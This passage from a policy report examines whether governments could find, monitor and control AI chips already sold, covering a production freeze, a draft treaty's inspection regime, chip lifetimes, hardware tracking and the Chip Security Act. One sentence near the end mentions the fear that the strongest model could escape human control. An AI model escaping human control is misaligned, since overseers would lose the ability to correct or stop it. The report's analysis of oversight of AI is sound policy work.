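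An early freeze has a much larger effect than a late one because a freeze affects only the flow of new chips and leaves the existing stock alone. By the start of 2029, two more years of growth would have given developers four to nine times as much computing power for experiments as they had at the start of 2027. They would also need only another 1.2 years to reach an automated coder, leaving little time for the missing chips to matter. The late freeze stretches those 1.2 years to about 2.2. It has a larger effect on the next stage, because developers must then get from an automated coder to superintelligence without any more computing power.

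The exact dates are very uncertain. A 2029 freeze would be much more useful in the view of someone who expects an automated coder in 2035, because it would come six years before the milestone instead of one. The result also depends on how much computing power helps research. Computing power would account for about half of the growth in research effort if ten times as much of it made researchers only 1.5 times as productive, and about four-fifths if it made them five times as productive. The estimate of 2.5 times comes from people's impressions, since nobody has measured the effect by cutting off a developer's supply of chips.

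The explanation also leaves out AI systems that do some of the research. These would reduce the effect of a freeze, because part of the work would no longer depend on the number of people. But they would also need chips for their experiments, and in the model, more programming work alone can make research at most fifteen times as productive. The person who did the calculation thought these omissions might roughly cancel out. One of the commentators who think the existing chips are enough expected a worldwide halt to chip production to slow progress by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.

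The general conclusion that an early freeze does more than a late one depends much less on these assumptions. It follows from the fast growth of computing power and the fact that a freeze removes no chips. An early halt to production would also leave inspectors with fewer chips to find. If the extrapolation from sales is right, the stock at the end of 2026 will be more than two and a half times what it was a year earlier.

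Governments are very unlikely to agree on a worldwide freeze by the start of 2027. On the model's default settings, a freeze on new computing power alone would then gain them between one and nine years, and each further year of negotiation would bring that closer to one. Governments that start late could gain more time only by also restricting what developers may do with the chips they already have.

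## Treaty and verification studies: whether chips already sold can be found and monitored

To enforce a freeze or a ban on large training runs, governments would have to find the chips already sold and check how they are being used. No government has attempted this on a large scale, so the evidence comes from a detailed draft treaty, studies of possible inspection methods, and the history of arms control.

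### What the MIRI treaty would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for dealing with chips already sold. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The treaty sets a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty could not realistically stop people from running these models, so it forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

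The hardware rule would require any cluster of more than 16 H100e to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of the chips in them. It would then have to give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

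Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at 16 H100s partly because of how long a cluster that size would need to exceed the training limit. They calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, reaching 10^24 would take five years. A much higher cluster limit would let somebody finish a forbidden run unobserved in a few months, while a lower one would affect more hobbyists and be even harder to enforce.

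The cluster limit is less effective at enforcing the rule on further training of existing models. At the faster speed, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could exceed that rule's limit of 10^23 FLOP after 73 days. The cluster's memory would restrict which models the owner could modify, and how heavily.

### The evidence that would locate chips

Scher and colleagues would have governments find the largest clusters first. Their timetable closely follows how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden run:

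| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

On this schedule, inspectors would reach most clusters shortly before those clusters could pass the limit. But the calculation assumes that each cluster trains alone. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips training together could in principle pass the limit in little more than a day, well before inspectors arrived on day 10. The schedule also allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's 120-day deadline for a full register.

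The search would start with the sales records that chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors have for the past few years. Scher and colleagues think that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Owners would have to report any cluster above the limit, and governments could offer them money or cheap electricity to move their chips to a monitored site. Officials could then compare the sales records with the owners' reports to look for buyers who had not come forward.

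Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, which uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors would also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm that nobody had turned them into data centres. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful for much smaller ones.

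Finding small clusters depends more on people. Investigators could watch the black market, make undercover purchases, and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory but very useful to foreign inspectors, who may have no other source of information from inside a state that is hiding chips.

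They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They claim only that governments could verifiably gather the majority of AI chips. These are informed judgements, since nobody has published a trial in which one team hid a cluster and another tried to find it.

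Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful in an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought that searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide 5,000. Running 5,000 H100s takes about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, mostly for work unrelated to AI.

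They therefore recommended tracking the chips themselves, from the factory onwards. This works well for new chips. For a chip sold three years ago, investigators would have to reconstruct its history from old records, which may end at the point where somebody smuggled or resold it.

### How many chips a regime could afford to miss

The larger the stock of chips, the more thorough the search has to be. Suppose governments want fewer than 10,000 H100e to remain untracked. That many chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, roughly one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the world has 20 million H100e, governments have to account for 99.95% of them.

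The table repeats the calculation for other totals and for allowances of 320 H100s (enough for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP) and 160,000 H100s (enough for a 90-day run of Grok 4's size).

| Untracked chips allowed (H100e) | Stock of 1.6 million (end of 2023) | 20 million (end of 2025) | 50 million (about the end of 2026) | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.9994% | 99.9997% |
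| 10,000 | 99.4% | 99.95% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| 160,000 | 90% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

To keep the number of untracked chips below 10,000, inspectors could have missed no more than one chip in 160 at the end of 2023 and one in 2,000 two years later. With a stock of 100 million, they could miss only one in 10,000.

Most of the stock is easy to account for because chips are concentrated in large data centres. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners, xAI and the Chinese companies that held chips legally had about 80% of the world's capacity, and governments could probably find nearly all of that 80% quickly.

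But the other 20% came to about 4 million H100e, which is 400 times the allowance of 10,000. Some of those chips belong to other cloud companies with large, visible sites. The rest include an estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and even if investigators found 98% of those, the remaining 13,000 would exceed the allowance. The investigators' best hope might be the Chinese government, which would have search powers at home that American investigators lack, but it would have to be willing to use them.

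Public estimates of the stock are far too rough to show whether a regime has met such a standard. The gap between Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's shipments and the company's own figures is about 90 times the allowance. Governments would need the makers' records of individual chips and would have to match each chip to a location or a certificate of destruction. If owners falsely reported one chip in 2,000 as destroyed, they would use up the whole allowance at the end of 2025.

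Checking registered chips is easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors try to locate a random sample of the chips an owner has declared. If one registered chip in 2,000 had disappeared, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If one in 10,000 had disappeared, they would need to check about 30,000. Both samples are small compared with a stock of 20 million, but this method can't detect unregistered chips.

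An allowance of 10,000 is also stricter than it needs to be if the missing chips have many owners. The MIRI treaty allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100e, and 625 of these would contain 10,000. Chips scattered this way are much less dangerous than 10,000 in one hall, as long as nobody can buy them up or train across them. Training across them is becoming more feasible as decentralised training improves. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response.

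### Comparison with arms control

Earlier treaties also began with lists of what each side already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty and the START I treaty of 1991. Members of the first submitted inventories of their large warships, and under the second the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons. START I allowed each side to deploy up to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so inspectors who missed one warhead in 2,000 would have overlooked at most three on each side.

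Arms control can work despite small violations when each side's security depends on its strength relative to the other. Three extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with 6,000 each. A regime meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of AI has much less room for violations, because the danger comes from the amount of hardware in one project, and 10,000 hidden chips could train a model of GPT-4's size.

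Inspectors could also have far more sites to cover than chemical and nuclear inspectors do. According to Scher and colleagues, countries declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If 1 million H100e were split into clusters of 100, there would be 10,000 sites to inspect, and clusters of 16 would raise that to more than 60,000. The treaty therefore requires owners to bring small clusters together.

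Negotiators have sometimes responded to such problems by banning only what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 permitted underground nuclear tests because other countries would have struggled to detect them. An AI treaty could begin with clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents and cover smaller ones later, though Scher and colleagues warn that this phased approach would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

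### What inspectors can check with today's chips

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that owners are using their declared computing power as they claim, and that nobody is using any in secret, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. A cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 30% of hidden clusters, a state planning to cheat would build a hidden cluster and face about a 30% chance of being caught.

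The two studies broadly agree on which methods are ready:

| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Usable soon, but with uncertain results |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | Whether known chips could join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
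| Network taps and power sensors | What known chips are computing | Needs development, but could work with existing chips |
| A sealed enclosure with a separate secure processor | Where a chip is and what it is doing | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Security features inside the chip | Where a chip is and what it is doing | At least two years, and probably new chips |

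Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they think states could probably get around the electronic methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. For now, a verification regime would depend mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants.

Their conclusions also apply only to large projects, which they define as those using thousands of AI chips for several months. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when it runs on far fewer chips. Their study is therefore little evidence that inspectors could enforce a limit of 16 H100e.

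Even in a known data centre, a small share of unexplained chip time could be enough for a forbidden run. In one approach to checking this, the owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. If they can't explain 1% of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the owner could have used the equivalent of 1,000 chips for something else. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A regime that aims to account for 99.95% of the world's chips therefore needs to account for their time almost as precisely.

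Slower data links between groups of chips would let inspectors avoid examining the computations themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but very slow external ones. Such a group could still exchange text with users, but it could not efficiently share the updates that a large training run needs.

The idea has two weaknesses. Newer training methods need much less communication, so the links might have to be very slow. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about three months, so the MIRI treaty would need smaller groups or additional checks. If no method proved good enough, Scher and colleagues would have owners switch off their chips and inspectors confirm that they stayed off. People would then lose the benefits of the models those chips were running.

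### Barnett's case for acting early

Barnett asks how governments might become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He lists fifteen ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four reversible: cheaters learn to defeat the monitoring equipment, AI companies gain too much political influence, states refuse international inspection, or states are unwilling to punish violations.

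Six others would be difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips and of new production. The remaining five, including the spread of better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

Three of the four reversible losses are political. A government that refuses inspectors today might admit them after a crisis or a change of leader. Meanwhile, chips keep spreading and training methods keep improving, and those changes would be much harder to undo. This is a good reason to make technical preparations before governments are willing to act.

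Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than existing ones, because they come from so few factories. Chips already in use may have changed hands without a record, or may be in military data centres that a state would not want rivals to enter. A government that expects a treaty might also stockpile chips. Barnett thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. States could still bring chips back from hidden facilities, but only if their leaders strongly wanted to.

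Tracking new chips would gradually cover most of the world's capacity, but it would not make the chips already sold any easier to find. If tracking began at the end of 2026, with about 50 million H100e already sold, and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, governments would be tracking 84% of the stock after two years. The rest would be the 50 million H100e sold before tracking began. If governments waited until the end of 2027, the untracked stock would be about 125 million H100e.

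Barnett recommends several measures that would be fairly cheap today. Governments could identify existing stockpiles, enforce export controls better and require companies to report their hardware. Next-generation chips could report their location. Small customers could rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips, so the hardware stays in a few large sites. He also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are.

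He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so governments may recognise the point only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early. His argument is convincing for cheap measures such as a register of chips, which would be useful even if the danger were far away. It is weaker for an immediate halt to training, because the same uncertainty means the point could be many years off.

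### Whether states would accept inspection

Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept such intrusive checks today, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

That precedent helps, but AI inspectors would ask for more in some respects. Most of the sites belong to private companies, and the machines hold trained models, research code and customers' data. A frontier model copied during an inspection would be very valuable to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore favour equipment that lets an inspector run an agreed test and see little more than a pass or a fail, but nobody has yet shown that such equipment could withstand a determined state.

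Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. Baker and colleagues cite the same attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that a severe shock can produce cooperation quite quickly. A treaty that depended on such a shock would begin at an unpredictable date, when the stock of chips would probably be much larger than it is today. Governments would then have little time to develop the equipment that would make inspection acceptable.

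Voluntary registration would be easier to agree on, but Scher and colleagues think it would fail because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips. A state might declare every chip and still be unable to prove it had. The satellite images and purchase records that Barnett suggests for sensitive sites could reduce this suspicion, though they would do little to rule out small clusters.

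Inspection also can't prevent an open breach. If China left the treaty and took back the 1.8 million H100e it had at the end of 2025, it could in principle repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days, provided the chips could work as one machine. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might have little time to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing models and governments would be more likely to sign.

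### Whether defences should replace control

Some researchers think governments can control AI through chips only for a limited time. Lennart Heim took this view in a June 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He wanted a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He thought that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were then ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

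But he thought no policy could realistically keep powerful models out of people's hands forever. Once they spread, he would rely on the leaders' stronger models for defence.

Heim also co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, which reached a similar conclusion two years later. They think it is probably impossible to indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computing power or capability. Inspection could instead ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. If the defences needed more time, governments could limit chip production and perhaps the largest research experiments, though this would have major drawbacks.

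Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may have no good defence, and that defences against others may come too late.

The two sides also worry about different dangers. Heim's approach makes most sense against people who misuse a model that is behind the frontier, because defenders then have a stronger one. MIRI mainly fears that the strongest model will itself escape human control, in which case defenders could not rely on it. Someone who shares that fear has reason to want a long halt, even if it is very hard to enforce.

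### Costs and the concentration of power

A regime strong enough to find hidden chips could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that inspection could expose secrets, slow innovation, and concentrate information and power. They would limit inspection to very large projects and require several parties to approve any use of equipment that can switch chips off.

The MIRI treaty goes much further. It would cover clusters that cost about $500,000, restrict some AI research and keep track of the people able to do it. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each could veto the council's decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would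 control the most powerful technology in the world.

That reply depends on how likely such a superintelligence is. A reader who expects it soon may accept a great deal of monitoring to prevent it, but one who thinks it is decades away would be giving up freedoms now for a distant benefit. The reply also doesn't show that every part of the treaty is necessary. Barnett's milder proposal to steer small buyers towards cloud services has its own drawback, because it would give more business to the few companies that already own most of the chips.

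Much of the intrusion comes from the low cluster limit. Heim said in 2023 that he would worry about a chip in a group of 10,000, but not about one in a group of 100. A limit of 100 would spare many universities and small companies. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in less than two years sixteen chips will be able to do what a hundred can do today. A regime meant to last a few years could therefore leave most small owners alone, while one meant to last decades would have to monitor more and more of them unless it also stopped the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

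## Reliability data: how long chips last, and what controls on new chips can achieve

Chips eventually stop working, so governments might be able to control every new chip from the factory onwards and wait for the old ones to fail, instead of searching for them. This would work only if the old chips fail faster than better methods make the remaining ones more useful, and if the controls on new chips are effective.

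### Failure, retirement and resale

Unlike a chip that has broken beyond repair, one that a cloud company retires usually still works. The company replaces it because a newer model does more work with the same electricity and floor space, and may then sell it to somebody who has neither the money nor the permission to buy a new one. Retirement therefore reduces the company's holdings but not the number of chips a determined actor could use.

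A typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI, though it says the exact figures are disputed. Part of the dispute is about accounting, and concerns how long a chip stays profitable. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and in late 2025 critics such as the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of assuming too many years, which makes their profits look higher. A chip that is no longer profitable in a commercial data centre after four years could still train a model for someone who can't get anything better.

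Second-hand chips are probably a small share of the total. In an early-2025 study of Nvidia's installed chips, Epoch AI calculated that if chips stay in their first data centre for three years on average, resold ones make up less than a twelfth of all capacity, because the stock is growing so fast. But a twelfth of 20 million H100e is still about 1.7 million, roughly ten times what a 90-day training run of Grok 4's size would need. The same study found that A100s and H100s seemed to sell for about half their original price two years after release.

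Controls on new chips would change how long owners keep their old ones. If the controls stopped production, owners would have nothing better to buy, so they would probably repair old chips and keep using them. If the controls let production continue, cloud companies would go on replacing their hardware, and old chips would move from large, known sites to smaller buyers. To prevent this, governments would have to buy the retired chips or make owners prove they had destroyed them.

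### How often chips fail

The published failure rates cited by Epoch AI differ by a factor of three. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each chip. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 chip-related failures while training Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which is about five failures a day, or one every nine years for each chip.

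If every failure were permanent and chips failed at a constant rate, Titan's figure would mean losing 29% of the chips each year, and Meta's about 10%. The true losses are probably lower, because some failures are repairable. But Titan's chips were a much older design, and a 54-day run on fairly new H100s can't show how they will perform at six years old.

Epoch AI's model uses an average chip lifetime of five years, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. With an average of three years, its estimate of Nvidia's installed capacity in early 2025 falls from about 4 million H100e to 3 million. With nine years, it stays at about 4 million. Chip lifetime makes little difference to the estimate because most of the chips were new. It would matter much more if no new chips were being added.

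### Waiting for twenty million chips to fail

The table shows how many H100e would remain if sales stopped when the world had 20 million. It covers two constant rates of loss and a case in which chips fail at the ages assumed in Epoch AI's model.

| Years after sales stop | Losing 10% a year (H100e) | Losing 25% a year (H100e) | Epoch AI's lifetimes (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.6 million | 8.4 million | about 15 million |
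| 5 | 11.8 million | 4.7 million | about 6 million |
| 7 | 9.6 million | 2.7 million | about 0.7 million |
| 10 | 7.0 million | 1.1 million | about 2,000 |

The remaining chips would also become more useful as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the stock's overall capability grows 2.7-fold a year when 10% of the chips fail each year (3 × 0.9), and 2.25-fold when 25% do (3 × 0.75). After five years, the surviving chips could do 143 times as much as the full stock could at the start with 10% annual failures, or 58 times as much with 25%.

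The last column differs because it assumes that chips wear out at roughly the same age. What the stock can achieve still rises for about six years, to nearly 90 times its starting level, but then falls, and by about year eleven it is back where it started. On that assumption, waiting eventually works. However, this result depends on how many chips survive to twice the average age, and Epoch AI chose its curve to estimate the size of a growing stock, not to predict how many chips last that long. Owners who could not buy replacements would also have good reason to repair their chips and take parts from broken ones.

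At constant rates, the wait would be much longer. The stock would take 26 years to fall from 20 million H100e to 10,000 if it shrank by 25% a year, and 72 years if it shrank by 10%. In 90 days, 10,000 H100e could complete about one and a half training runs of GPT-4's size. If inspectors quickly found the four-fifths of capacity that large, known owners hold, the remaining 4 million would take 21 or 57 years to fall to 10,000.

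Failures are a bigger problem for large projects than for small ones. At the rate in Meta's run, a cluster of 160,000 H100s would have nearly fifty failures a day, and more if the chips deteriorated with age. But a group that only wanted to run a trained 1-terabyte model would need thirteen H100s. If it started with twenty-six and lost 10% of the remaining chips each year, it would still have thirteen after six and a half years.

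### Two conditions that could make waiting work

The first possibility is that methods stop improving so quickly. The stock's abilities would shrink only if the yearly efficiency gain were below 1.11-fold with 10% of chips failing each year, or below 1.33-fold with 25% failing. Most published estimates of the gain are at least 2-fold. In the AI Futures Model calculation, freezing computing power roughly halved the speed at which methods improved. Halving the speed of a threefold yearly gain leaves a gain of about 1.7-fold, so the stock's abilities would still grow 1.6-fold a year at the lower failure rate and 1.3-fold at the higher one. A regime that relied on waiting for chips to fail would therefore probably also have to restrict research, unless a fixed supply of chips slowed research much more than it did in the model.

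Old chips could also stop mattering if enough new ones appear. They would certainly become a small share of the total. In Epoch AI's early-2025 study, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the A100 fell from 87% of the company's installed capacity in late 2022 to 21% two years later. But that generation's capacity rose slightly over the same period, to about 820,000 H100e, which on paper is enough for five simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size.

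A shrinking share also protects people only from threats that defenders can counter with more computing power, such as cyberattacks. The two conditions conflict, because new chips can outnumber old ones only if production continues, which gives researchers more computing power for the experiments that improve methods.

### What controls in new chips would do

Controls on new chips could still stop the untracked stock from growing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, divides verification into checks on where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. The main proposals for building such checks into the hardware are location reporting, operating licences and proof of workload.

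Location reporting usually relies on how long a message takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot travel faster to make it seem closer. The method works as long as nobody can copy the key or reply on the chip's behalf.

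With an operating licence, a chip would work only while it held a valid permission. Barnett similarly proposes tamper-resistant chips that must prove their location to function. He argues that the mechanism must always be on, since one that the owner can switch off can't rule out the chip's use elsewhere.

Proof of workload would show what a chip has been computing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe mechanisms that could report how much compute a training run used and how its chips were connected, and could also enforce rules. They concluded from a workshop of specialists that robust versions needed further research. Barnett thinks monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand attacks by a state.

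Location reporting is the most mature of the three. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version would be feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

### What could be added to chips already sold

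The H100 demonstration matters because millions of those chips are already in use. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built a location feature as an optional software update, using security functions that its chips already have. The other controls are harder to add later:

| Control | In new chips | On chips already sold |
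|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Software is available, but tamper-proof hardware needs more research | A software update, if the owner installs it |
| Operating licence | Would have to be part of the design to be hard to remove | Probably unreliable, since the owner controls the software |
| Proof of workload | Prototypes | Network taps, power sensors or sealed enclosures at the site |

All of these retrofits need either a cooperative owner or an inspector who has already found the chip. Somebody who bought smuggled chips would not install the update. Retrofits could still make it cheaper to keep track of registered chips, because inspectors would need to visit only a sample of those that report and could concentrate on any that stop reporting.

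Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available at no cost in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November, the company said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which had been optional, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 19 million AI chips that all makers had sold by September 2025, and a smaller share of today's total.

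Governments can also regulate how people use installed chips without changing the hardware. The Commerce Department's new rule on Chinese access to chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that, under this rule, a data centre can also need a licence to start supplying a Chinese company with significant computing power from certain chips it already has. However, the rule relies on the data centre to know its customers and report them honestly.

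### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

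The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies send abroad. Mechanisms that would qualify include periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks by software or firmware, so a chip could satisfy the law without any new technology.

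*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises details of the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The first requirement would take effect up to a year after the law passes, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for them, and that a register of exported chips would be optional. The last point seems important because a future treaty would need such a register.

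A law passed in December 2026 might therefore not require tracking until December 2027, when the stock could be two and a half times as large. The law would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. The March text does cover chips that are re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country, so it might cover some older chips when their owners lawfully resell them.

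The Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill next year. The new bill would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

### Objections on security, cost and trust

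Nvidia has opposed putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. A remote way to disable chips would be a valuable target, since whoever gained control of it might be able to shut down data centres in many countries. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the law would not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. This answers the objection to location reporting but not to Foster's planned licences, which would need to stop an unlicensed chip from working. So the controls that are easiest to defend on security grounds do the least to stop an owner who has decided to break the rules.

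Software checks can also be fooled. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, concedes that they are less robust than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smuggling cheaply, because a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for commercial smuggling, but weaker for a state or for a group that needs only a few dozen chips.

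The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's decision to make some customers use Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that basic tracking is feasible. The technology also looks cheap, as Infobae reports that a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found location signals the least expensive of the options.

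Opponents worry more about losing customers than about the price of the software. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Its author, who voted for that law in Congress, writes that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. If AI chip buyers also switched to non-American suppliers, controls on American chips would cover less of the world's new computing capacity. He points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

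The comparison is a fair warning for the long run, but foreign buyers have few alternatives now because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing capacity that Nvidia does. Huawei's growth in China is also weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to location checks, since American export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

Customers may object more strongly to checks on what they compute. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI argues that even raising the possibility of reporting customers' workloads to the American government would damage foreign trust. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* replies that location tools can confirm where a chip is without monitoring its user. That is true, but enforcing a treaty that limits training runs would also require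 knowing what the chips are computing, and there is no equally simple answer to objections to that kind of check.
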